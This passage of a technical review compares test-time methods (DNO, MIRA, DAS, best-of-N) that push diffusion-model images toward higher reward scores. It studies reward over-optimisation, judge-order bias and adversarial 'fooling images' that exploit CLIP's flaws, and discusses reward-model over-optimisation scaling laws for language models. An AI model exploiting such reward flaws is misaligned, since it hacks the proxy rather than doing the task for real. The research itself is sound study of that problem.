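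| Method | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| Best-of-10 | 27.48 | 21.35 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.57 | 3.31 |
| DNO | 33.70 | 22.29 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.59 | 3.33 |

All four other scores rose with DNO, including two that measure how well the image follows the prompt. DNO evidently doesn't always sacrifice the prompt, at least when the target depends on the prompt. But although DNO scored 6 points higher than best-of-10 on HPSv2, its ratings were almost no better. Two people rated 50 images per method, so they could have missed a small difference.

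### GPT-4o as the judge

In most of the comparisons in *MIRA*, GPT-4o chose between two images for the same prompt. The prompts covered the 45 single animals, pairs of animals, and animals with objects. MIRA won more than half of the comparisons in 62 of 63 combinations of opponent, prompt set and reward. In the remaining combination, DyMO, a method that steers sampling with several objectives, won slightly more often than MIRA on the Aesthetic Score for animals with objects. Against DNO, MIRA's win rate ranged from 58 to 80 per cent.

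When optimising the Aesthetic Score, MIRA won against ordinary images 60 per cent of the time, while best-of-50 won 56 per cent of the time and DNO won 42 per cent. The test used 45 prompts, so the difference between MIRA and best-of-50 is two images.

In these comparisons, MIRA had five minutes per image, far longer than most sampling methods take. In a further test, MIRA ran for the same time as each competitor took on average. FK Steering and CoDe select promising unfinished images during sampling, and DAS is designed to sample in proportion to reward instead of maximising it. The table shows MIRA's win rates in per cent and each competitor's peak memory. MIRA used 9 GB.

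| Competitor | Aesthetic Score | Darkness | Brightness | Competitor's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FK Steering, 16 images | 57.78 | 75.56 | 73.33 | 21 GB |
| DAS, 8 images | 37.78 | 77.78 | 80.00 | 24 GB |
| CoDe, 20 images | 55.56 | 73.33 | 77.78 | 25 GB |
| Best-of-50 | 53.33 | 80.00 | 82.22 | 3 GB |

On the Aesthetic Score, MIRA's win rate against best-of-50 fell from 62 per cent in the main comparison to 53.33 per cent (24 of 45 prompts), which could easily be chance. Against DAS it won 17 of 45, which isn't conclusive either, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

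The large wins on brightness and darkness are less likely to be due to chance, but they partly reflect the choice of rewards. Ordinary samples rarely include a very bright or dark picture, so methods that select among samples have little to choose from, while methods that follow a gradient can push an image much further. These tests therefore measure how well a method reaches unusual images as well as how well it keeps them faithful to the prompt.

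The judge's instructions also influence the results. GPT-4o was told to choose the image with more of the target property that still matched the prompt, and to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening, oversimplified shapes and completely white or black images. These criteria are sensible, but they closely match DNO's known faults, so a method that changes the picture very little has an advantage.

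GPT-4o can also be sensitive to the order of the images. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) showed it 2,500 pairs in both orders and asked which image was more interesting. For 36 per cent of the pairs, it chose whichever image came second both times. Zhai and colleagues report randomising the order for people but don't report doing so for GPT-4o. If MIRA's images usually came second, its win rates could be much too high.

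*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found that newer judges are also imperfect, with GPT-5 agreeing with human preferences on 70 to 72 per cent of image pairs in two benchmarks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 75 to 77 per cent. GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DNO on the Aesthetic Score 80.00 per cent of the time, almost the same as the human participants. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't validate GPT-4o's judgements of MIRA against best-of-50 or DAS, where the images are probably much closer in quality.

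### MIRA-DPO and JPEG compressibility

MIRA needs the reward's gradient. For rewards without one, Zhai and colleagues propose MIRA-DPO, based on direct preference optimisation, a method of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It works on two noises at once:

1. Generate an image from each noise and score both.
2. Call the noise with the higher-scoring image the winner and the other the loser.
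3. Calculate D = S₀ − S for each noise, and change both noises to lower −log sigmoid(β(D_winner − D_loser)).
4. Return to step 1, and output the winner after the last round.

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as D_winner rises above D_loser. The update therefore lowers S for the winner, the opposite of what MIRA's penalty does. D stands in for the reward in the derivation, but in MIRA it is drift to be kept small.

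The reward is used only to pick the winner. All the derivatives come from S, so the reward gives no direction in which to change either image. Two different rewards that gave the same winners would produce identical updates. In ordinary preference training, many comparisons adjust one set of shared weights, so the model can learn what the preferred outputs have in common. Here there are only two noises, and comparing their images doesn't show how to make either file smaller.

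The test used JPEG compressibility as the reward and two prompts, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit. Over 50 steps, DNO's pictures became nearly blank, while those from MIRA-DPO kept the animal and its colour. Zhai and colleagues report significant compression but no file sizes, so it is unclear how much reward was lost by keeping the animals. Lowering S may itself favour plainer pictures, which compress well. Choosing the winner at random would test this, because if the files shrank just as much, the reward would have contributed little to the compression.

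## DAS: sampling in proportion to reward instead of maximising it

MIRA looks for a high-scoring image and subtracts a penalty for drift. DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) aims instead to draw images at random from a distribution that favours high scores. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, argue that this avoids over-optimisation because the distribution also depends on how likely the generator was to make each image. Their experiments support the claim that DAS does little damage, but the distribution itself is probably not the main reason, because with their settings sampling from it comes close to plain maximisation.

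### The reward-tilted distribution

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x, and r(x) the image's reward. DAS is meant to sample from

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z

where α is a positive number and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two images were equally likely before and one scores higher by α, it becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. A large α leaves the generator's output almost unchanged, and as α approaches zero, only the highest-scoring images remain.

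This distribution is also the best possible compromise between reward and drift. Suppose that one can choose any distribution q and wants to maximise

E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over images drawn from q. Taking the logarithm of the definition of p* gives r(x) = α log p*(x) − α log p(x) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms with log p(x) and leaves

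E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q ‖ p) = α log Z − α KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the divergence in the second is smallest when q equals p*, so the best choice of q is p*.

DAS's objective resembles MIRA's, but DAS measures the divergence from everything the generator might produce for the prompt, not just from the images that belong to one original noise.

### When a rare flaw takes over

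Suppose a generator can make only three images. One is ordinary, one is good, and one is flawed but gets the highest score from the reward model.

| Image | Reward | Generator | p* at α = 0.4 | p* at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 90% | 42.5% | almost 0 |
| Good | 6 | just under 10% | 57.5% | 0.02% |
| Flawed | 8 | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 99.98% |

A search that found the maximum reward would always return the flawed image. At α = 0.4, sampling from p* returns it about once in 1,200 draws, and the good image is the most common result. At α = 0.1, almost every draw is the flawed image.

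The difference comes from the objective, which is the reward minus α times the divergence from the original generator. A sampler that always returns an image the generator makes once in a million draws has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At α = 0.4 the penalty is 5.5 points, which reduces the flawed image's score from 8 to 2.5, well below the unmodified generator's average of 5.1. At α = 0.1 the penalty is only 1.4 points, which leaves the flawed image at 6.6, above that average.

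The flawed image becomes more common than the good one when α falls below the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. Here that threshold is 2/log(100,000), or about 0.17. If the flaw were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would fall only to about 0.11. Rarity therefore gives limited protection, because the threshold is proportional to the difference in rewards but depends only on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Best-of-N is safer in this respect, since it can't make any image more than N times as likely, however high its reward.

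### Guiding a group of unfinished images

We can't draw from p* directly with a real generator. We could make many ordinary images and pick one with odds proportional to exp(r(x)/α), but a few dozen images would rarely include any of the best. DAS uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which gradually applies the weighting to unfinished images, called particles, as they are generated.

At every step, the network's estimate of the clean image gives a provisional reward, r̂(x_t). The method also uses a number λ_t that rises from 0 to 1 during sampling and controls how much this provisional reward counts. The procedure is:

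1. Draw N ordinary starting noises, one for each particle.
2. Take one step of a stochastic sampler with every particle, but first shift the mean of the step by σ_t² (λ_{t−1}/α) ∇r̂(x_t), which points towards a higher reward. (This is the proposal.)
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the factor given below.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, choose N new ones from the current group with odds that match the weights, then make the weights equal again. (This is resampling. It copies some particles and drops others.)
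5. Return to step 2 until no noise remains.

The factor in step 3 is

[p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / m(x_{t−1} | x_t)] × exp((λ_{t−1} r̂(x_{t−1}) − λ_t r̂(x_t))/α)

Here p(x_{t−1} | x_t) is the probability of the step under the ordinary sampler, and m(x_{t−1} | x_t) is its probability under the shifted one. The ratio lowers the weight of a particle that has moved somewhere the ordinary sampler would rarely go. The exponential raises the weight of a particle whose provisional reward has improved.

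Resampling depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one particle has 85 per cent of the weight and the others have 5 per cent each, the effective sample size is about 1.4, so the group is barely more useful than a single particle.

DAS uses the reward's gradient only in step 2. It backpropagates through the reward model and one evaluation of the network, whereas DNO backpropagates through the whole sampler. DAS does not change the starting noises, so in noise-search terms it adjusts only the noise added during sampling and selects among the results.

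The correction for unlikely steps is less effective when N is small. Only the particles' relative weights matter, so if every particle drifts in the same direction, the correction largely cancels out. With one particle, it has no effect and DAS just follows the gradient.

### Tempering

Early in sampling, the network's estimate of the clean image is blurred and its reward is unreliable. If the method gave these early rewards full weight, it could permanently discard particles that would have become good images.

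Tempering, the gradual increase of λ_t, reduces this problem. After s steps, λ equals (1 + γ)^s − 1, up to a maximum of 1. With γ = 0.008, the usual setting, the provisional reward has about 8 per cent of its full influence after 10 steps, 49 per cent after 50 and all of it after about 90. Both the gradient's shift and the weights depend on λ, so tempering also keeps the early steps close to the ordinary sampler's.

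Kim and colleagues tested DAS with and without tempering, using the Aesthetic Score as the target and ImageReward as a cross-reward check. Without tempering, the images had low ImageReward scores even with 32 particles. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both, and the unfinished images stayed closer to the range the generator normally produces. A faster schedule and one that adapted to the weights gave similar results.

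This comparison also shows that the protection comes from the route a small group of particles takes, which tempering changes. The final distribution p* is the same with and without tempering, so if p* were enough to prevent over-optimisation, both versions should have avoided it.

### Rewards that DAS did not target

Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 sampling steps and 16 particles. Kim and colleagues compared DAS with generators fine-tuned on the same reward, including DDPO and AlignProp, and with three guidance methods that follow the reward's gradient during sampling but don't weight or resample a group of images. They checked the results with HPSv2 and ImageReward. They measured variety by the average LPIPS distance between images and by Truncated CLIP Entropy, which reflects how spread out the images' CLIP vectors are.

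When the target was the Aesthetic Score and the prompts were animals, the fine-tuned generators mostly scored high on the target but lost variety and scored poorly on the other rewards. The guidance methods avoided these losses but gained little on the target. DAS reached target scores similar to fine-tuning's without the same losses.

One version of AlignProp included a KL penalty, so in principle it should have reached the same p* as DAS. But its training usually ended in unrecognisable images, and Kim and colleagues had to use versions from earlier in training for the comparison. They explain that fine-tuning minimises KL(q ‖ p*), which is averaged over the images the tuned generator makes, so the generator is hardly penalised for leaving out other kinds of good image. In toy examples with several clusters of points, the fine-tuned models missed some of the clusters, while DAS found them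 all.

The next table gives the results with PickScore as the target. PickScore and HPSv2 are plain cosine similarities here. DiffusionDPO is SDXL fine-tuned on human preferences.

| Generator and method | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP entropy | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 46.0 | 0.662 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 46.0 | 0.647 |
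| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 46.1 | 0.568 |
| SDXL, DiffusionDPO | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 46.7 | 0.61 |
| SDXL with DAS, 4 particles | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 46.1 | 0.608 |

ImageReward, which unlike HPSv2 doesn't share CLIP with the target reward, rose by 0.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.58 on SDXL, and variety hardly changed. Weak optimisation doesn't obviously explain these results, because DAS raised PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 3.6 points (cosine times 100), close to the 4 points that DNO gained in ten minutes on other prompts.

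Another experiment compares methods at almost the same target score. Each method could query the Aesthetic Score only 1,024 times, as a black box, and trained a small substitute network on the results. SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator against that substitute, reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.88 but an ImageReward of −0.31. DAS with four particles reached 6.77 and 1.25 on the same measures, and its average LPIPS distance was 0.66, compared with 0.51 for SEIKO. This is good evidence that DAS damages images less than SEIKO's kind of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how DAS compares with noise search.

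DAS also reduced JPEG file sizes without producing empty pictures. With 4,096 scored images and the same kind of substitute network, the average size fell from 116 kB to 71 kB while the CLIPScore stayed at 0.26. The example images have plainer backgrounds but still show the animals. The reduction is modest compared with that from the evolutionary search that produced single-colour pictures. The substitute network also receives only CLIP's vector for each image, so it may not have offered the same shortcuts as the real file size.

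In one example, DAS seems to have followed the prompt less reliably when the reward depended little or not at all on it. Kim and colleagues combined the Aesthetic Score, which doesn't take the prompt into account, with CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches it. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS drew the dog consistently only when the Aesthetic Score had less than 90 per cent of the nominal weight. The fine-tuned generators sometimes left the dog out at lower Aesthetic Score weights too.

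Kim and colleagues did not ask people to rate the images, and they did not compare DAS with DNO or ReNO. In the time-matched test in *MIRA*, MIRA did better than DAS on brightness and darkness, but the result on the Aesthetic Score was inconclusive.

### What the guarantee requires

Kim and colleagues prove that averages over the weighted particles converge to the averages under p* as the number of particles, N, grows. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The proof assumes that the reward and its gradient are bounded and that the unfinished images stay within a limited region. It covers a simpler form of resampling than the one used in the experiments.

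The DAS paper's experiments suggest more about tempering than its theorem proves. The theorem shows only that tempering never raises an upper bound on the variance of the estimates, so the variance itself could still go up.

DAS also needs a stochastic sampler. With a deterministic one, two copies of a particle would follow the same path and end as the same image, so resampling would only reduce the number of different candidates. Flow models are normally deterministic, but as *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) explains, they have stochastic counterparts with the same distribution of images at every noise level, so DAS can still be used with them. Copies made near the end of sampling have little noise left to separate them, so the finished particles from one run may be similar, and getting varied images may require separate runs.

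### How small α was in the experiments

DAS used α = 0.01 for the Aesthetic Score and α = 0.0001 for PickScore. At α = 0.01, one extra point multiplies an image's relative probability by e^100, or about 10⁴³. A flawed image that scored one point above a good one would therefore dominate p* unless the generator was at least 10⁴³ times less likely to produce it. Some images are that rare, because the generator works in a space with thousands of dimensions, so p* would still exclude the most extreme ones, but a flaw that turned up once in a billion draws from the generator would no longer be rare under p*.

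If DAS had sampled p* accurately, it might have over-optimised badly. The three-image example shows how using a small number of particles could prevent this. At α = 0.1, p* consists almost entirely of the flawed image. But suppose we draw 16 ordinary images and pick one with odds proportional to exp(r(x)/α). The 16 include the flawed image only 16 times in a million, and the good one 81 per cent of the time. This procedure approximates p* poorly, but it usually gives a much better picture than sampling p* accurately would. DAS could still reach the flaw more often than this, because it uses the gradient to guide its proposals rather than relying on chance alone.

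Using more particles moves the output closer to p*, which might then make the images worse. Kim and colleagues tried up to 128 particles with PickScore as the target, and DAS kept scoring higher than best-of-N and a simpler particle method on both PickScore and HPSv2. They report no decline in HPSv2, though 128 particles are still very few for such an extreme distribution.

Users have to choose α for each reward. Kim and colleagues suggest trying powers of ten from 0.1 down to 0.0001 with four particles, then refining the best value. Judging these trials by the target reward alone will tend to favour a small α, which is the setting most exposed to flaws in the reward. *DeRaDiff* describes the same dilemma for fine-tuned generators, where weak regularisation leads to reward hacking and strong regularisation limits the improvement. Its method changes the strength during sampling, so the generator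 needs to be fine-tuned only once. Trying different strengths therefore takes less computation, but choosing among them still requires some measure of quality other than the target reward.

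## How gradient-based and gradient-free search differ in exposure to reward flaws

Searches that follow the reward's gradient have turned black ducks white and left a requested fly out of the picture. Gradient-free searches have failed too, in the worst cases producing all-white images. The gradient-based searches usually raised their target score much further than the gradient-free ones, so their failures could come from the gradient itself or from more optimisation. A simple model of a single search step helps to separate these two explanations.

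### What one step gains

Let r(z) be the score of the image made from noise z, and let g be the gradient of r at z. A small step δ changes the score by about g·δ, so a small step of length s along g gains about s‖g‖, the most that any step of that length can gain under this approximation.

A random step of the same length is almost at right angles to the gradient. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If a search tries N random steps and keeps the best, then

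(gain of the best random step) / (gain of the gradient step) ≈ m/√d

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 200, m is about 2.75. SDXL's starting noise has 65,536 entries, and √65,536 is 256, so the best of 200 random steps gains about 1 per cent as much as one gradient step.

A search can also take a weighted average of its random steps, as ZO-SGD does. A step of length s in the direction of that average gains about √(N/(N + d + 1)) times as much as the gradient step. The table gives the shares for the spaces discussed so far, assuming the whole gradient lies in the space being searched.

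| Numbers to adjust | Where | Best of 4 | Best of 200 | Weighted average of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | coarse part of SDXL's noise | 6% | 17% | 66% |
| 16,384 | starting noise, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.8% | 2% | 11% |
| 65,536 | starting noise, SDXL | 0.4% | 1% | 6% |
| 835,584 | all the noise in DNO | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The assumption matters because a randomly chosen subspace of 256 dimensions would contain only about a sixteenth of the gradient's length, and 17 per cent of a sixteenth is again about 1 per cent. A small space speeds up the search only if the reward responds strongly to changes within it, which fits the poor result Ye and colleagues got from a random subspace.

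The table still overstates how well gradient-free search performs, because it compares steps of equal length. On a curved reward, each search should choose its own step length, and the best possible gain is then proportional to the square of the slope in the chosen direction. If the curvature is the same in every direction, gradient-free search needs about d/m² rounds of 200 candidates to match one gradient step, which is 34 rounds in 256 dimensions and about 8,700 in 65,536.

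### Flaws and improvements in the same proportion

A search can be faster without being biased towards flaws. Suppose the score is the sum of real quality and an error, and their gradients are at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4. The gradient of the score then has length 5, so a step of length 1 along it adds 5 points, of which 1.8 are real improvement and 3.2 are error.

The best of 200 random steps in SDXL's noise space adds only about 0.054 points to the score, but on average 36 per cent of that gain is real improvement, the same share as for a gradient step. The shares match because selecting random steps by score favours only movement along the score's gradient. For small steps, gradient-based search therefore accumulates improvement and error faster, but not a higher proportion of error.

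In the same example, searching a subspace with fewer dimensions would not by itself protect the image. If the subspace contained the direction of real quality but not that of the error, every point gained would reflect real quality. If it reduced both slopes by the same factor, 64 per cent of each gain would still be error, and the search would only get there more slowly.

Best-of-N does not take small steps, since two independent draws of SDXL noise are about 362 apart, but it can still be compared with gradient search by supposing that the score is exactly linear over the whole noise space. The best of 200 draws would then score 2.75 standard deviations above the average draw, and a gradient search could gain the same amount by moving the noise a distance of only 2.75. Moving every draw this far would put the noise 3.8 nats from its usual distribution, compared with at most 4.3 nats for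 best-of-200. At equal gain, the two searches would therefore return almost the same kind of noise.

The difference is that gradient-based search can keep raising the score. In the tests in *MIRA*, best-of-50 gained 0.74 points of Aesthetic Score, while DNO, which uses gradients, gained 3.68. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 50 draws would average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation would be about 0.33 points and DNO's gain would be about 11 standard deviations. Reaching that level with independent draws would take more than 10²⁷ images. Because the scores are so far apart, a comparison between DNO's images and those from best-of-50 is weak evidence about the effect of using gradients.

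### Many small flaws

The linear model omits one reason gradients could be worse than selection among independent draws, even at equal reward. Gradients depend on how steep the score is, while selection depends on how high it is, so a small flaw that makes the score steep but not high could affect gradients more.

In a simplified example, real quality rises steadily along one direction of noise space, with a standard deviation of one point across ordinary draws. The reward also has 1,000 flaws, each a small wave along its own direction that raises or lowers the score by at most 0.01 points and repeats every 1 unit. The waves mostly cancel in an ordinary draw, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. They account for about 5 per cent of the score gained by choosing the best of 200 draws.

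For a gradient step from the same starting noise, the share is about 66 per cent, because the waves are steep and the step can climb all of them at once. A search that continued to the top of every wave would gain 10 points from error alone, several times the 2.7 points of real quality that best-of-200 finds.

If rewards behave like this, the important distinction is between local search and independent draws. Zero-order search with small steps would climb the waves in the same proportion as gradient-based search, but far more slowly, which may be why it looks safer at the budgets researchers have tried.

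### Fooling images for CLIP

Research on adversarial examples, inputs built to make a network give a wrong answer, suggests that reward models do have flaws of this kind. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that CLIP would match to many unrelated captions. They used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks as captions and maximised the lowest of the ten image-caption cosine similarities, so the image had to match every caption.

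They searched in three ways:

- Gradient ascent on the pixels started from a random image and ran for 1,000 steps.
- A restricted version started from an existing picture and could change each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- CMA-ES, a gradient-free evolution strategy, searched the compressed images that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into pixels. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates.

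The real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. Free gradient ascent reached about 0.54 with all ten titles, although people could not recognise anything in the image. The image from the restricted version scored 0.45 to 0.49 and still looked like a picture, with some unnatural patterns on its surface. CMA-ES reached about 0.33 for most titles, slightly more than the real artworks.

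The gradient-free search, CMA-ES, also fooled CLIP, but it scored about 558,000 images and ended with a much lower score than the gradient searches. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the missing gradient and the more constrained space. They had CMA-ES search compressed images, which have 7,056 numbers instead of 338,688, because they considered pixels too numerous for an evolution strategy to search directly. The result is consistent with the slowdown that the linear model predicts in high dimensions, but the experiment can't measure that slowdown because the gradient searches and CMA-ES worked in different spaces.

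Changing CLIP removed some flaws but left others, which gradient ascent exploited more effectively than CMA-ES. CLIP's vectors for images and for texts lie in separate regions. Moving the two regions closer together reduced the share of real photographs that the old fooling images outscored, for 25 kinds of object, from 98 to 100 per cent down to 1 to 3 per cent. But when Freiberger and colleagues searched again on the modified model, free gradient ascent found an image that outscored 63 per cent of the photographs, and CMA-ES found one that outscored 39 per cent.

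The restricted gradient search also fooled BLIP, the network behind ImageReward, and SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. Every reward in an ensemble of CLIP and BLIP rewards is therefore vulnerable, though one image may not fool them all.

Noise search is more limited than these attacks because it can reach only images that the generator makes from some noise. Even CMA-ES used only the decoder here, without the diffusion process. The results show that the reward networks have flaws, but not how many of those flaws a noise search can reach.

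### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning as ways of maximising the same reward for language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. As each method raised the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then levelled off or fell.

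As drift, measured by KL divergence, increased, reinforcement learning improved and over-optimised the answers more slowly than best-of-N. But the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods. If that held for images, two searches that reached the same reward would do about the same damage, whatever method they used.

However, neither method follows the gradient of the reward model. The reinforcement learning that Gao and colleagues used needs only the score of each finished answer, and its gradients are computed through the language model that writes the answers. It could therefore miss small, steep flaws that a search following the reward's gradient would exploit. The study supports comparing searches at equal reward, but it doesn't show what a comparison with DNO or ReNO would find.

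For reinforcement learning, the curve of the gold score has a simple form. With D for the square root of the KL divergence,

R(D) = D(α − β log D)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The derivative is α − β − β log D, so the gold score peaks at D = e^(α/β − 1) and falls from there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. There GPT-4's judgements took the place of the gold score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

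More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true quality of the possible answers has a standard deviation of σ, and the reward is based on M comparisons. Any method of choosing answers that stays within a KL divergence of K can improve the average quality by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

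where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, the data can't support any further improvement, so extra optimisation risks exploiting errors. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, with best-of-N as well as with a method that reweights answers by reward.

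Aouad and colleagues suggest letting K grow in line with log(pM). As a very rough illustration for images, ImageReward's training data contain 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. If every comparison were informative about every prompt, this would allow a divergence of about 11.8 nats. If each were informative about only one prompt, about 15 comparisons would be relevant to a given prompt, allowing about 2.7 nats. Best-of-200, at up to 4.3 nats, falls between these values. Nobody has tested the law on image rewards, and its constants could be quite different for them.

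There is some evidence of the same rise and fall in image generation. *ROCM* (2025) describes fine-tuning a few-step generator with a penalty on drift. As the penalty weakened, actual preference for the images rose and then declined.

But generators with nearly equal rewards can still differ in image quality. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares two fine-tuned generators with PickScores of 22.82 and 22.78. The second, which came from a method that also trains the reward against the generator, won 70 per cent of comparisons of image quality. How a method raises the score can therefore matter, at least when the training signals differ.

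### Do gradients exploit high frequencies?

Ye and colleagues blame the damage in DNO's images on fine patterns that reward models respond to too strongly. Such oversensitivity is plausible, since the restricted attack on CLIP raised the score with small changes to many pixels. But Ye and colleagues' own theory of how noise becomes an image makes it harder to explain how a gradient search of the starting noise would produce these patterns.

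In that theory, the sampler multiplies a small change at frequency ω by a gain G(ω), which falls as frequency rises. By the chain rule, the gradient passes through the same factor on its way back:

∂r/∂z(ω) = G(ω) × ∂r/∂x(ω)

where x is the finished image in compressed form. A step along this gradient then passes through the sampler again, so it changes the image in proportion to G(ω)² × ∂r/∂x(ω). With the values for SDXL, G at eight times the frequency is 26 per cent as large, and its square is 7 per cent. Fine patterns are therefore attenuated twice. If high-frequency starting noise really had the negligible effect that Ye and colleagues describe, a gradient search of the starting noise could hardly exploit it.

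This doesn't rule out the explanation, because there are far more fine patterns than coarse ones. A band of frequencies eight times higher contains 64 times as many patterns. If the reward were equally sensitive to every pattern, the higher band would contribute 64 × 0.07, or about 4.5 times as much to the gain of a gradient step. A gradient search can use thousands of weak patterns together. Whether it does depends on how sensitive the reward is to each frequency, which Ye and colleagues did not measure.

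The explanation better fits a search that also changes the noise added during sampling, as DNO does with a stochastic sampler. Noise added near the end passes through only a few more steps, so its fine patterns should weaken much less before reaching the image than those in the starting noise. This is an inference from the theory, which Ye and colleagues derived for a deterministic sampler, and no experiment has tested it directly.

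Existing examples only partly fit the theory. The textures that deteriorated in the rerun of DNO fit it if the rerun used the stochastic version. The oversaturated colours that Chang and colleagues saw on SDXL-Turbo also fit, because they are a coarse fault and the search changed only the starting noise. The images in CARINOX's test without a length penalty seem not to fit, because they became noisier even though that search also changed only the starting noise. However, they came from one-step generators, to which the theory may not apply, and the cause could have been that the noise vector became too long.

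A fairly small experiment could settle this part of the question. It would run DNO twice on the same prompts, changing only the starting noise in one run and only the later noise in the other, and stop both runs at the same reward. Comparing the final images with the originals would show which frequencies each run had changed. If the explanation is right, the run that changed the later noise should have added more fine detail, and people should find its textures less natural.

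Some flaws in reward models are easy to see, unlike fine patterns. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody asked for. A generator may produce such text from ordinary noise, so best-of-N could select for it too. The remedy was an additional reward that checks each image for this fault. Such a check works with any search method, but only for faults that someone has already noticed.

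### Can both claims about noise constraints be right?

*MIRA* argues that constraints on the noise are not enough to prevent over-optimisation, while Ye and colleagues claim that SES prevents it by restricting the search to a subspace of the noise. The two claims need not contradict each other, because SES restricts the direction of the changes instead of their size or the probability of the noise.

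SES relies on small changes to the noise having large effects, which *MIRA* treats as a problem. The images SES produces could still be natural if the directions that lead to flaws are mostly outside the subspace it searches.

To support its general claim, *MIRA* would need to show that, at the same reward, searches that constrain the noise in various ways, including to a subspace, damage images more than searches with an image penalty do. Its experiments don't include a subspace method.

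Ye and colleagues would need to show that the subspace still protects images under a strong search, such as a gradient search of the same 256 coefficients. Under the linear model, one gradient step gains about six times as much as the best of 200 random steps in that subspace, so the search would soon reach scores at which flaws should appear if the subspace contains them.

### The missing test

An experiment with four versions of the same search would answer most of these questions. Two would follow the exact gradient and two would estimate it from scores alone. In each pair, one would search the full starting noise and the other only its coarse part. All four should use the same rule for updating the noise and rescale it to the usual length after each update, so that only the gradient and the search space differ.

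Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be a practical generator because both DNO and SES have results on it. Its initial noise has 16,384 entries, and three levels of the Haar transform would leave 256 coarse coefficients. A deterministic sampler would add no further noise during sampling, so later noise would not affect the comparison. At DNO's longest setting of ten minutes per image, 200 prompts would take about 33 GPU-hours for each combination of gradient version and reward.

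Each search would save its images as the score rises, and the comparison would use the first image to reach each of several fixed gains. With PickScore as the target, SES raised the average on this generator from 20.80 to 22.79 in 200 evaluations, and zero-order search reached 22.32. Most searches should therefore be able to reach gains of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. If any version failed to reach the required gain on a prompt, the comparison would have to exclude that prompt for all four. It would also have to report the number of excluded prompts, since they are probably the difficult ones.

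Gains this small may not visibly damage the images, so the test should also give the gradient-free versions a much larger budget and include brightness as a reward with prompts for black animals, where failures appear early. It could also use the Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, and ImageReward, which isn't built on CLIP.

People would then see two images for the same prompt in random order, without knowing which search made each one. They should judge separately which looks more natural and which fits the prompt better, because a search can harm one quality without the other. Some pairs should include the original image, or the study could show only which search did less harm. Detecting a 60 to 40 preference with 80 per cent probability takes about 200 independent pairs, and detecting 55 to 45 takes nearly 800.

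| Result at equal reward | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No difference between exact and estimated gradients, or between the two spaces | Damage depends mainly on how far the score has risen |
| Exact gradients do more damage, but only in the full space | They exploit flaws that the coarse subspace excludes |
| Exact gradients do more damage in both spaces | They also exploit coarse flaws |
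| The subspace reduces damage with both kinds of gradient | The subspace protects images whichever search is used |

A fifth version, using the exact gradient in a random 256-dimensional subspace, would show whether any benefit came from the low frequencies or just from having fewer numbers to adjust. The comparison should also include best-of-N, because search with estimated gradients is still local. If small, steep flaws are the main danger, both local searches would do more damage than best-of-N's independent draws at the same reward, and using exact rather than estimated gradients would make little difference.

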